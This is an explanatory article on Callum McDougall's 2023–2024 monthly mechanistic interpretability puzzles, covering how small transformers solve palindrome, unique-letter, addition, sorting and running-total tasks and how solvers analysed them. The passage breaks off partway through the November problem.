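# Callum McDougall's Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability

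## What the monthly problems were and how they worked

Callum McDougall published the Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability, a series of puzzles about small neural networks, between July 2023 and January 2024. For each one, he trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a single simple task and gave readers the trained model. Readers already knew what the model did and had to work out how it did it by tracing the computation through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

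The puzzles accompanied the interpretability chapter of ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training course for AI safety engineers that McDougall founded. July's puzzle appeared only on the course's own website. From August he also announced them on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where much AI safety research first appears, and McDougall (2023), in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, gathered those later ones into a sequence. With July's, that makes six:

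| Month | What the model does |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Decides whether a sequence is a palindrome |
| August 2023 | Gives, at each character, the first character that has occurred only once so far |
| September 2023 | Adds two numbers written as digits |
| October 2023 | Sorts a list |
| November 2023 | Decides whether a running total is positive, negative or zero |
| January 2024 | Finds how many places a Caesar cipher has shifted the letters of a text |

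Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* revived the format in 2026, after the series had ended. ARENA's interpretability chapter still listed McDougall's problems in August 2026, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026).

ARENA was still new in 2023, and its first run had only five full-time participants. McDougall led the second, a six-week course from 22 May to 30 June. According to O'Rourke and McDougall's *ARENA 2.0*, the course spent five days on neural-network basics, eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on training at scale, and ended with a project. Participants rated the interpretability chapter highest. Many more people studied the material online, and by September the course's Slack group had over 300 members. The monthly problems probably served this wider group more than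 the course participants, since the first one came out after the course had ended. McDougall went on to a research stream at SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and later worked on interpretability at Anthropic and then at Google DeepMind.

### The parts of a small transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, and in these puzzles a token is usually one letter, digit or number. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding to get a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. It usually adds a second vector for the token's position. The result is the first state of the residual stream, which holds one vector for each position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. *how transformers think* (2025) compares the dimensions of the stream to memory slots, since whatever a layer writes tends to stay there until another layer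 changes or removes it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at a position into logits, one score for each possible output. The model predicts the output with the highest logit.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. In *An Analogy for Understanding Transformers* (2023), McDougall had compared a transformer to a line of people, each holding a token and trying to guess the token of the person in front. An attention head lets each person ask everyone behind them a question. The query is the question, the keys determine who answers, and the values determine what information comes back.

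In symbols, write $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$. A head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds to position $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

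Here $d$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors, and the four $W$ matrices are its weights. These matrices affect the head's output only through two products. $W_Q W_K^T$, the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, determines how an attended token changes the logits. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues described this way of analyzing a head in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 Anthropic paper.

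Multiplying the QK circuit by the embedding on both sides, or the OV circuit by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other, gives a table with the vocabulary along both edges. With a vocabulary of ten letters, the table has a hundred entries, few enough for a person to read. For a language model with fifty thousand tokens, each table would have two and a half billion entries, which is one good reason to practise on toy models.

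Take a vocabulary of three letters and the sequence c, a, b. Suppose a head's QK table gives a score of 4 when the current token is b and the attended token is c, and 0 for every other pair. At the last position, the head then puts $e^4/(e^4+2)$, or about 0.965, of its attention on c. Suppose the OV table has 5 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so attending to a letter raises that letter's logit. The logit for c goes up by about 4.8 and the other two by about 0.09 each, so the model predicts c, which the head has copied from the first position to the last. With −5 on the diagonal, the same head would suppress c.

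Separate circuits determine where a head attends and what it writes, which causes characteristic mistakes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* gives the example of a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Its OV circuit raises the logits for "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whatever the current word is, so it also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. A solver who has read the two tables can predict such errors before running the model.

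In a two-layer model, a head can also use what an earlier head wrote, which is called composition. Suppose a head in layer 0 marks each position with the token just before it. In the sequence a, b, c, a, the position of b then carries the mark "a came before". A head in layer 1 at the final a can use that mark to find b and copy it, which is a good guess if the sequence repeats. This is K-composition, because the mark changed the later head's keys. In V-composition, the later head picks up information that an earlier head left at a position, so the information travels in two hops. Composition can also happen through the queries. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* notes that researchers sometimes call such chains virtual attention heads, because the effective computation is spread over several ordinary heads. Solvers number layers and heads from zero, so head 1.0 is head 0 in layer 1.

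Many transformers also have MLP layers, which are made of simple units called neurons. These layers transform each position separately and nonlinearly; for instance, their output can change sharply when an input crosses a threshold. McDougall's August and September models had no MLP layers, so beginners didn't have to interpret the part of a transformer that researchers found hardest to understand.

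Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final logits are nearly a sum of separate contributions. A solver can therefore use direct logit attribution to see which head raised which answer's logit. The sum is approximate because of layernorm, a rescaling step that depends on the whole vector. To check that a component matters, the solver uses ablation, which means removing or replacing the component's output and measuring how much worse the model performs.

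### Casper's challenges and Nanda's case for toy tasks

McDougall designed the series in the spirit of two challenges that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had posted in February 2023. Casper's aim was more critical, because he thought interpretability researchers kept choosing models and tasks that suited their methods, so their successes gave little idea of how the methods would do elsewhere. So he made up two secret labelling functions, trained a network on each, and asked for the function's program and a mechanistic explanation. One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. The other was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers below 113 and output 0 or 1.

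Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both that spring, and needed about 24 working hours for the core of each solution. Their explanation of the image network was a clear success. Casper revealed in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the secret rule depended on each image's distance from one particular picture, a handwritten 1. Images very close to it or very far from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that detected the picture, 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that did nothing. To test this account, they replaced neurons' activations with activations from other images wherever it implied that the swap should make no difference, and 93 to 94% of the model's labels stayed the same. Casper regretted publishing the picture as a hint, because somebody used it to find the function just by playing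 with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability.

The pair had less success with the transformer. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim, writing as StefanHex (2023), reported that they had understood the mechanism but had not found the labelling function. When they froze the attention pattern at its average, the model still labelled 92.7% of all number pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% for the intact model. Almost all the computation happened in the embeddings. They concluded that the model had memorised the shapes of the two regions and filled in the gaps, so it contained no formula to recover. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" and warned that if networks mostly interpolate between remembered points, the tidy algorithms researchers find in toy models are a poor guide to what they will find in real ones.

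A later solver disputed this in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, arguing that the transformer does contain a coherent algorithm. When the number pairs are laid out on a grid, each row follows one of six colour patterns, with at most two points where the colour changes. The sum of four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 matched 98.7% of the model's outputs. Attention also mattered more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected, since leaving two of the eight heads unfrozen raised agreement with the intact model from 92.9% to 98.9%. On whether the model learned a coherent algorithm, though, the two accounts seem closer than they sound, because a separate rule for each of 113 rows is still a sort of lookup table and far from Casper's few lines of code. The solver also cautioned that the proposed mechanism might be wrong.

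McDougall referred readers to Neel Nanda for the argument that algorithmic tasks, which have an exact rule for the right answer, are worth studying. Nanda is an interpretability researcher whose teaching material was the basis for much of ARENA's interpretability chapter, and he had written a post about these tasks in his series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He called them interpretability on easy mode because the models are tiny and do only one thing, and the correct answer is known for every input.

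His best argument for them was his own work on grokking, in which a toy model explained something puzzling about training. In grokking, a small model first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts getting unseen examples right. Nanda trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and worked out its method from the weights. It converted the numbers into waves, added them using trigonometric identities, and converted the result back. He then looked for this mechanism earlier in training and found that it had formed gradually while performance on unseen examples looked flat. The sudden improvement came when the model lost its memorised answers.

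Nanda also recommended the tasks as practice for beginners and as a check on new methods, though he said he was less excited about them than about some other kinds of open problem. His suggestions included sorting lists, which closely resembles McDougall's October problem, and adding five-digit numbers, which closely resembles the September one.

McDougall published the task along with the model. He wrote that the series was mainly meant to help people get used to standard tools, such as direct logit attribution and the software library TransformerLens, and not to break new ground. He also hoped it would be fun. Casper's complaint about hand-picked tasks applies fully to the series, so a solved problem is weak evidence that the methods would work on a model whose task nobody chose. Knowing the task does help beginners catch mistakes, because they know the right answer to every input and can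 test a guess about the mechanism within minutes. But it may also lead them to expect a particular algorithm and see it in the plots whether or not it is there. Nanda admitted that he had not expected the waves in his own model.

### The rules

McDougall set out the rules in the August announcement and referred newcomers to it in his later posts. He strongly recommended ARENA's material on transformers and interpretability, or something equivalent, as preparation, and suggested the July solution to anyone unsure how to start. The task and setup code were on a web page, which linked to a browser-based Colab notebook containing the same code.

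Solvers had until the end of the month. They could work in groups and share general strategies, but McDougall asked them to keep specific findings about the model to themselves until the deadline. They could submit a notebook, a code repository, a document with screenshots or any other sensible format. He promised to name everyone who sent a solution and to single out the best, and said that later problems might carry a cash prize. He planned to publish his own solution with the next problem.

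McDougall expected a submission to describe the mechanism, including the QK and OV circuits of particular heads and any other route the model used, such as the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Submissions also had to support the description with evidence, such as attention plots, direct logit attribution, ablation, or patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input. Solvers could go further by identifying the directions in the residual stream that carried a piece of information, or by building adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make the model fail. The August model was about 99% accurate, and McDougall had knowingly left its weaknesses in. He treated the failures as a side issue, but they allowed a stricter test than he required, because using the mechanism to work out which inputs will break the model is stronger evidence for an explanation than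 plots that are merely consistent with it.

McDougall had no marking scheme; when asked how he picked a winner, he said he chose the highest-quality solution of the month. By then he had started giving occasional hints in the Slack group and was playing down the competition, hoping more people would find the problems accessible.

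## The first problems, July to September 2023

### July: the palindrome classifier

July's model had two layers with two attention heads in each. It took 20 tokens between a START marker and an END marker and classified whether they formed a palindrome. A sequence is a palindrome if all ten pairs of tokens match, the first with the twentieth, the second with the nineteenth and so on.

Two layers suit this task well. A head in layer 0 can attend from each position in the second half to its mirror position, bringing the two tokens of each pair together. A head in layer 1 can then collect the ten results at END. McDougall expected much the same approach to work for August's problem, which makes sense because both tasks depend on detecting that the same token appears in two places.

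The trained model got certain sets of sequences wrong. Alejandro Acelas reused it in a set of interpretability challenges modelled on cybersecurity contests. He set every weight in one of the layer-0 heads to zero and asked solvers to write in new weights by hand, without using gradient descent (the automatic procedure that trains networks) or looking at the original weights. According to Acelas, the right weights for that head make the classifier perfect. So the network was big enough for the task, but training had found a worse solution.

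### August: the first unique letter

In August, each input was a question mark followed by a string of letters from a to j. At each letter, the model had to output the first letter that had occurred exactly once so far. For the string a b a c b, the right answers are a, a, b, b, c. The answer is a until a repeats at the third position, then b until b repeats at the fifth, which leaves only c.

The model had two layers with three heads in each. McDougall trained it on all positions at once for 50 passes through the training data and released the best version, which was 99% accurate.

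His solution starts from path decomposition, a technique from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It splits the logits into a sum with one term for each route from input to output. Write $E$ for the matrix of embedded tokens, $U$ for the unembedding, $A^h$ for the attention pattern of head $h$ and $W^h$ for its OV circuit. Leaving layernorm aside,

$$\text{logits} = EU + \sum_{h} A^{h} E\, W^{h} U + \sum_{g,\,h} A^{h} A^{g} E\, W^{g} W^{h} U$$

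where the first sum covers all six heads and the second covers each pairing of a layer-0 head $g$ with a layer-1 head $h$. That makes 16 routes: one direct, six through a single head, and nine through two heads. Each has a small table of its own that shows how much a letter at the start of the route raises or lowers each letter's logit at the end. McDougall found that some of these routes suppress letters that have occurred more than once, and others boost letters that are likely to be the answer.

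The suppressing routes begin with duplicate-token heads, layer-0 heads that attend from a letter to an earlier copy of the same letter. In McDougall's example, the second and third a in a string both attend back to the first a through head 0.2. Positions can't attend to later ones, so only the later copies can carry evidence of the repetition. Head 1.0 then attends back to those copies and lowers the logit for a. Through K-composition, the duplicate-token head's output at a repeated letter makes layer-1 heads attend more to that position. Through V-composition, that output also becomes part of what the layer-1 head passes on, which helps lower the repeated letter's logit.

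Suppression alone would not identify the first unique letter, because several letters may have occurred only once. The boosting routes favour early letters. Some layer-0 heads attend to early letters that differ from the current one, and layer-1 heads use the result to raise those letters' logits. This helps because an early letter is more likely to be the first unique one, and a letter that differs from the current one has not just been repeated. At the second position this evidence is conclusive, since the first letter is the right answer exactly when the second letter differs from it.

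These routes are hard to see in an attention plot. Many positions attend weakly to an early letter in layer 0, and a layer-1 head then attends weakly to all those positions, so no single link stands out. The tables for the 16 routes do show them.

A simplified scoring rule with made-up numbers shows how the two kinds of route can together produce the right answers. A letter gets one point for every position after its first appearance that holds a different letter, and loses three points if it has occurred more than once.

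| Letters so far | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | | | a |
| a b | 1 | 0 | | a |
| a b a | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 | | b |
| a b a c | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 | 0 | b |
| a b a c b | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 | c |

The rule gets all five positions right. It fails on a b c a b c d, where the answer is d, because the letter a gets five points from the letters after it and the penalty removes only three. A larger penalty would fix that string. In the real model, though, a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head that has to suppress several repeated letters has less attention for each. Solvers looking for adversarial examples might therefore start with strings in which a unique letter follows many repeats. McDougall suggested that adversarial examples could help solvers understand the model.

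The layer-1 heads also divided the alphabet among themselves:

| Head | Letters it boosts or suppresses |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | a, c |
| 1.1 | d, e, f, j |
| 1.2 | b, g, h, i |

Every letter belongs to exactly one head. This is vocabulary splitting, which appeared again in October's sorting model. It also means that one route can have opposite effects on different letters. The route through heads 0.2 and 1.0 suppresses a when a is repeated, but it boosts c, because head 0.2 attends to early copies of c and head 1.0 uses that output to raise c's logit. A solver who looked only at strings full of repeated a's would call head 1.0 a suppression head and miss that it also boosts c.

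McDougall guessed that a more even split of three, three and four letters would have worked better than two, four and four. He wrote that there were many ways the transformer could have implemented a better algorithm, and he attributed the one it learned partly to inductive biases, which make training favor some solutions over others. Solvers therefore couldn't deduce the actual algorithm by working out the best one. For example, nothing about the task suggests that a and c would share a head.

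McDougall checked the tables against direct logit attribution on particular strings. In one string that began with c, where c was the right answer for much of the sequence, the routes that raised c's logit most were the ones the tables had predicted. This is a fair test because the tables come from the weights alone, while the attribution comes from running the model. But it covers only chosen examples and doesn't explain the roughly 1% of answers the model gets wrong.

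He named Andy Arditi and Connor Kissane joint winners and gave Rick Goldstein an honourable mention. He praised both winners for thorough, rigorous analyses that explained the model's central workings. Arditi published puzzle models of his own in 2026, according to his Hugging Face profile.

### September: addition

September's model added two numbers. Its input was a sequence of digits with a plus sign and an equals sign, and it predicted each digit of the sum one position before that digit would appear. McDougall scored it only on the four positions where it predicted these digits. Like August's model, it had two layers with three attention heads each and no MLP layers.

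Pupils add from right to left so that each carry is ready when they need it. The model has to produce the leftmost digit of the sum first, so it needs the carry from the next column before it has written anything in that column. Call the digits in column $i$ of the two numbers $A_i$ and $B_i$, and count columns from the left. If no carry passes through more than one column, the answer's digit is

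$$C_i = (A_i + B_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 10, \qquad \text{carry} = 1 \text{ if } A_{i+1} + B_{i+1} \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

#### The carry rule

Whether two digits add up to at least ten is a yes-or-no question with a sharp threshold, the kind of thing an MLP layer would normally handle. This model used attention. A head in layer 0 ranks the digits in the order

$$0 > 9 > 1 > 8 > 2 > 7 > 3 > 6 > 4 > 5$$

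and attends to whichever of the column's two digits comes first. If that digit is 5 or more, there is a carry. For 7 and 4, the head attends to 7, and the sum is 11. For 7 and 2 it attends to 2, and the sum is 9.

The order looks arbitrary, but it gives the right answer for every pair of digits when no carry comes in from the right. To check this, go down the list. A pair that contains a 0 can't add up to more than 9, so the first entry is safe. Among the pairs that are left, the smallest digit is 1, so any pair with a 9 adds up to at least 10. Among those left after that, the largest digit is 8, so any pair with a 1 adds up to at most 9. The argument goes on like this to the end:

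| First digit in the order | Range of the other digit | Range of the sum | Carry? | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 | no | 19 |
| 9 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 18 | yes | 17 |
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 2 to 9 | no | 15 |
| 8 | 2 to 8 | 10 to 16 | yes | 13 |
| 2 | 2 to 7 | 4 to 9 | no | 11 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 10 to 14 | yes | 9 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 | 6 to 9 | no | 7 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 10 to 12 | yes | 5 |
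| 4 | 4 to 5 | 8 to 9 | no | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | yes | 1 |

The last column counts 7 and 4 separately from 4 and 7, and adds up to all 100 pairs.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the order ranks digits by their distance from 4.5, the midpoint of 0 and 9. Two digits add up to more than 9 exactly when their deviations from 4.5 add up to more than zero, and the digit farther from 4.5 determines the sign of that sum. If the two deviations are equal and opposite, as with 3 and 6, the digits add up to exactly 9 and there is no carry, so the smaller digit has to take precedence.

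This is the only one of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of the ten digits that computes the carry this way. The digit 0 has to outrank 9 because 0 + 9 gives no carry, 9 has to outrank 1 because 9 + 1 gives a carry, and the same reasoning fixes every neighbouring pair down to 4 and 5. McDougall found this ranking in the QK circuits at the positions that store the carry. The ranking would be hard to explain unless the head was computing carries, so this finding is the best-supported part of his solution.

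The rule is also easy for an attention head to carry out, since it needs only one score per digit. If each digit's score is 4 higher than the next one's in the order, a head choosing between neighbours such as 4 and 5 puts about 98% of its attention on the right digit, and closer to 100% when the digits are further apart. The hardest cases are neighbours, whose sums are always 9 or 10, right at the threshold for a carry.

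#### Digits on a circle

By the end of the second layer, the model represents its answer as an angle. The ten digits sit 36 degrees apart around a circle, and the model predicts the digit whose angle is nearest to the one in the residual stream. If we put 0 at 0 degrees, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the angle for 5. Dropping the full turn removes the tens digit, so adding the angles adds the digits modulo 10. A carry from the next column adds another 36 degrees and changes the 5 to a 6.

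McDougall found the circle by using singular value decomposition to identify the directions that matter most in the unembedding matrix, then projecting the residual stream onto the top two. For a point at angle $\theta$ and distance $r$ from the centre, the logit for digit $k$ is proportional to $r\cos(\theta - 36^\circ k)$. Since $\cos 36^\circ$ is about 0.81, the logits of the two neighbouring digits are only about 19% lower than the correct digit's. If the model misses a carry, the angle is off by $36^\circ$ and the answer is off by one.

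The model already stores the sum of two digits modulo 10 in a circular form after layer 0, though this form differs slightly from the final one. The carry is a separate direction in the residual stream. Some layer-0 heads collect the sum by attending equally to both digits. Others follow the carry order in reverse, so one head contributes the digit that another skips, and their outputs together contain both digits.

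How the model gets from two digits to the angle of their sum is the part McDougall left open. He guessed that it used trigonometric identities but did not have time to verify this conclusively. The difficulty is that a head that attends equally to two digits can only average what it reads. If each digit supplied its own point on the 36-degree circle, at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average would be

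$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha + \sin\beta) = \cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right),$$

a point at half the angle the model needs. For 1 and 2, the average lies at 54 degrees. For 5 and 8 it lies at 234 degrees, on the opposite side of the circle, although 3 and 13 end in the same digit. To get the right angle, the model has to double this one or multiply sines and cosines together. Averaging can't do either. In a model without MLP layers, that leaves the way attention weights change with the input, and layernorm.

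Nanda's modular addition model did use trigonometric identities, in a method researchers call the "clock" algorithm, which treats each number as a rotation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues later found that networks can also learn other algorithms for modular addition, including one they named "pizza", and that a single network can run several in parallel. A circle is therefore expected if September's model used the clock algorithm, but the circle doesn't show that it did.

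Researchers have since found circular number representations, one feature of September's solution, in much larger language models that were not trained specifically to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and proposed that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations, including those of the months when the model is asked which month comes six months after August.

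#### The second layer and repeated carries

The explanation of the second layer is the least certain part of the solution. The layer's heads mostly attend to their own position, and ablating them raised the model's error less than ablating heads 0.1 and 0.2 did. McDougall thought the second layer's heads were probably cleaning up layer 0's output and handling repeated carries.

But adding the carry to the sum requires a different shift for each digit. Moving from 0 to 1 on the circle requires adding the vector (−0.19, 0.59), while moving from 5 to 6 requires the opposite vector, (0.19, −0.59). If the carry were only a fixed direction, adding it could not turn every digit into the next one. A head that attends only to its own position couldn't make the adjustment either, because it applies the same linear map to every input, apart from layernorm. Either layer 0 stores the sum and carry less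 separately than the summary suggests, or layernorm and the remaining attention in layer 1 do more than tidy up.

Repeated carries are an even clearer gap, and McDougall explicitly set them aside. In 145 + 155, the last column adds up to 10 and carries into the middle column, where 4 + 5 becomes 10 and carries into the first. The right answer is 300. The carry rule uses only the 4 and the 5, so it misses the second carry and gives 200. This happens whenever a column adds up to exactly 9 and receives a carry. With random digits, 10% of columns add up to 9 and 45% of final columns produce a carry, so the simple rule would miss the carry out of the second-to-last column about 4.5% of the time. Those sums would make a good test set for finding out what the second layer does.

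Arditi sent in the best solution again. He used Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to find the most important directions in several of the model's weight matrices. Fourier transforms suit this problem because ten points evenly spaced on a circle, read in order from 0 to 9, form one cycle of a wave. McDougall also gave Cary Jin an honourable mention for the best explanation of how the model determines when to carry.

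McDougall received fewer strong solutions to the September problem than to August's. He blamed the problem, which was hard and gave solvers little to get started on, and said he hoped to fix this in later months. It can't have helped that he posted it late in September, after EAGxBerlin, an effective altruism conference, had taken up much of his time in the first half of the month.

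## The later problems, October 2023 to January 2024

### October: sorting a list

September's addition problem had brought in few strong solutions, so McDougall chose an easier model for October. It sorts lists and has a single layer with two attention heads and no MLP, so solvers had no composition to look for. He set a higher standard in return, expecting solutions to explain the whole model, present adversarial examples and say why those examples work.

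The input is an unsorted list, then a separator token, SEP, then the same list in order. At SEP and at each number after it, the model predicts the next number in the sorted list. McDougall found that the heads attend to the smallest number larger than the current one and copy it. SEP has no value of its own, so there they attend to the smallest number in the list. For his example, [7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3, 5, 7, 12], the rule works like this:

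| Current token | Candidates | Number attended to and predicted |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | 3, 5, 7, 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 7, 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 |

In McDougall's wording, a token attends to the first token larger than itself, where "first" means first in numerical order. The leftmost number larger than 3 is 7, which would be the wrong answer.

With a suitable QK table, a head can follow this rule without any information about positions in the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the current number is 3, the table gives 4 a score of −1, 5 a score of −2, and so on, while 3 and everything below it get −20. In the example list, 5 then scores −2, 7 scores −4 and 12 scores −9. The head puts about 88% of its attention on 5, 12% on 7 and almost none on 12. The numbers the model has already sorted also get almost no attention, because none of them is larger than the current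 one and so they all score −20.

One head is enough for this task. MatthewBaggins's *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* describes a similar one-layer model that attends to numbers larger than the current one, with more weight on the nearer ones. This pattern was clearest in models with one head, while models with more heads learned more complex algorithms. October's model divides the numbers between its two heads, much as August's layer-1 heads divided the alphabet. Head 0.0 handles numbers from roughly 28 to 37, and head 0.1 handles most of the others. If this is right, ablating head 0.0 should cause new mistakes mostly when the correct answer is in or near the range 28 to 37.

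#### Numbers close together

When a list contains three numbers x < y < z that are close together, x often attends more to z than to y, the right number. The model still predicts y, although a solver who saw this in an attention plot would expect it to skip y.

McDougall explains this using the OV table. When a head attends to a number, it raises that number's logit a lot, raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers a little, and lowers the logits of slightly larger ones. Since y is slightly smaller than z, attending to z raises y's logit a little, while attending to y lowers z's.

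Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Let x, y and z be 20, 21 and 22, and suppose 45% of the attention goes to 21 and 55% to 22. Suppose also that attending fully to a number adds 10 to its own logit, adds 6 to the logit of the number just below and takes 4 from the logit of the number just above. Then

$$\text{logit}(21) = 0.45 \times 10 + 0.55 \times 6 = 7.8, \qquad \text{logit}(22) = 0.55 \times 10 - 0.45 \times 4 = 3.7.$$

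The model predicts 21 by a wide margin. With these values, 21 keeps the higher logit until 22 gets more than about 78% of the attention. If the OV table only copied, 22 would have the higher logit once it got more than half.

So the attention can be fairly imprecise as long as the copying corrects for it. That may be why the model learned this arrangement. A perfect QK table has to jump from its lowest score at x to its highest at x + 1, which is hard for a small head to produce. If the scores climb more gradually, they peak a little above x, and z can outscore y.

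#### Large gaps

Lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers make the model fail. McDougall attributed this to the rarity of such lists in the training data, which he generated by choosing random sets of numbers without repeats. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained their own version of the model on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50, where the average gap was about 4.7. In lists like these, about one gap in 200 is 20 or more, and about one in 20,000 is 30 or more.

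Rarity explains why training left the fault in place, and the QK table suggests what goes wrong inside the heads. The score for attending from 3 to 40 affects the prediction only when the list has nothing between them, so training almost never corrects it. In the invented table above, 40 would score −37, well below the −20 for 3 itself, so the head would attend to 3 and predict 3 again. The real table will have different numbers, but a solver could search it for pairs where a distant number scores too low, then check whether lists with those gaps produce the mistake.

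#### More solvers and a looser format

McDougall received more submissions for October than for any earlier month. He credited the best solution to Vlad K, who had noticed the odd attention patterns around three close numbers and worked out why the model answers correctly anyway. This was a good choice, because the basic rule is fairly easy to guess from the task, but a solver could find the compensation in the OV table only by looking at the weights.

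By November McDougall was also posting his hints on Slack to extend the series' reach, and he still planned to credit the best solution there and in the next post. October's record came with an easier problem, which suggests difficulty had been keeping people away, though the series had also had more time to become known.

### November: the sign of a running total

November's model reads a sequence of integers and classifies the running total at each position as negative (0), zero (1) or positive (2). It has one attention head followed by one MLP layer. McDougall didn't expect it to be as hard as some of the earlier problems, but he warned that the MLP layer would be a different kind of challenge. The model has no final layernorm, so direct logit attribution is exact at that step.

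An attention head can't easily add up a sequence, because its attention weights always sum to 1. This head attends equally to every number so far, which gives it the average. Its OV circuit is essentially one-dimensional: it turns a number $s$ into $s$ times a fixed vector $u$. After $i$ numbers, the head's output is

$$\sum_{j \le i} \frac{1}{i}\, s_j\, u = m_i\, u, \qquad m_i = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_i}{i}.$$

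The average $m_i$ is the running total divided by the number of terms. Since that number is always positive, the average is positive, negative or zero exactly when the total is. McDougall's example sequence was [0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1]:

| Number | Running total | Average so far | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (zero) |
| +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 (positive) |
| −3 | −2 | −0.67 | 0 (negative) |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 1 (zero) |
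| +1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 (positive) |
| +1 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 (positive) |

The model keeps the sign of the total but loses its size. The total is larger at the last position than at the second, but the average is smaller. McDougall gave the sequences (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2) as another example. Their totals are 4 and 8, but both average 4/3, so the head's output should be the same.

#### What the MLP layer adds

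The direction $u$ lines up closely with the direction that raises the logit for "positive", and the opposite direction lines up with "negative". The head's output therefore gets more than half the answers right before the MLP layer runs. Although the task has three classes, a model that always answered "positive" would be right almost half the time if exact zeros are rare and positive and negative totals are equally common.

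Most of the difficulty comes from averages near zero. A running total of 1 after 20 numbers gives an average of only 0.05, and without the MLP layer the model usually classifies such cases as zero. The head's output changes only gradually, but the MLP layer turns it into a sharp distinction, so a slightly positive average gets a clear answer. McDougall found that neurons 0, 1, 3 and 4 respond to a positive average by raising the logit for "positive" and lowering the one for "negative". Neurons 2 and 7 do the reverse when the average is negative.

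This account fits the trained model well, but Dan Wilhelm, whose solution McDougall judged the best, showed that the task doesn't need an MLP layer.

#### Wilhelm's two attention-only circuits

Wilhelm's *cumsum transformer* starts from the same mechanism. He found that all 24 channels of the embedding, the individual numbers in each token's vector, directly encode the sign and size of the token. He also proved that an attention block with equal weights is equivalent to a single linear map applied to the average of its inputs. Without biases, the proof only requires taking the weights outside the sum:

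$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} x_j W_V W_O = \left(\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} x_j\right) W_V W_O.$$

This still holds when layers have biases, which are constants they add to their outputs. The attention weights sum to 1, so adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to their weighted sum, however long the sequence is.

Wilhelm then removed the MLP layer from McDougall's trained model and rewired the rest by hand. The altered model kept 100% accuracy, which McDougall wrote that he would not have predicted. It had a higher loss, the quantity that training reduces. Loss depends on how much probability a model assigns to the right answer, so a model can get every answer right and still have a high loss if it assigns those answers too little probability.

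Separately, Wilhelm designed an attention-only circuit from scratch. It has 38 weights and a lower loss than McDougall's original model. Rewiring the trained model showed that its other parts could support perfect answers without the MLP layer, and the new circuit showed that an attention-only design could also give the right answers higher probability than the trained model did.

A simplified model shows how both results are possible. Let the logit for "positive" be $am$, where $m$ is the average, the logit for "negative" be $-am$, and the logit for "zero" be a constant $b$. The smallest positive average after $n$ whole numbers is $1/n$. These logits therefore give the right answer for every sequence of up to $n$ numbers as long as

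$$0 < b < \frac{a}{n}.$$

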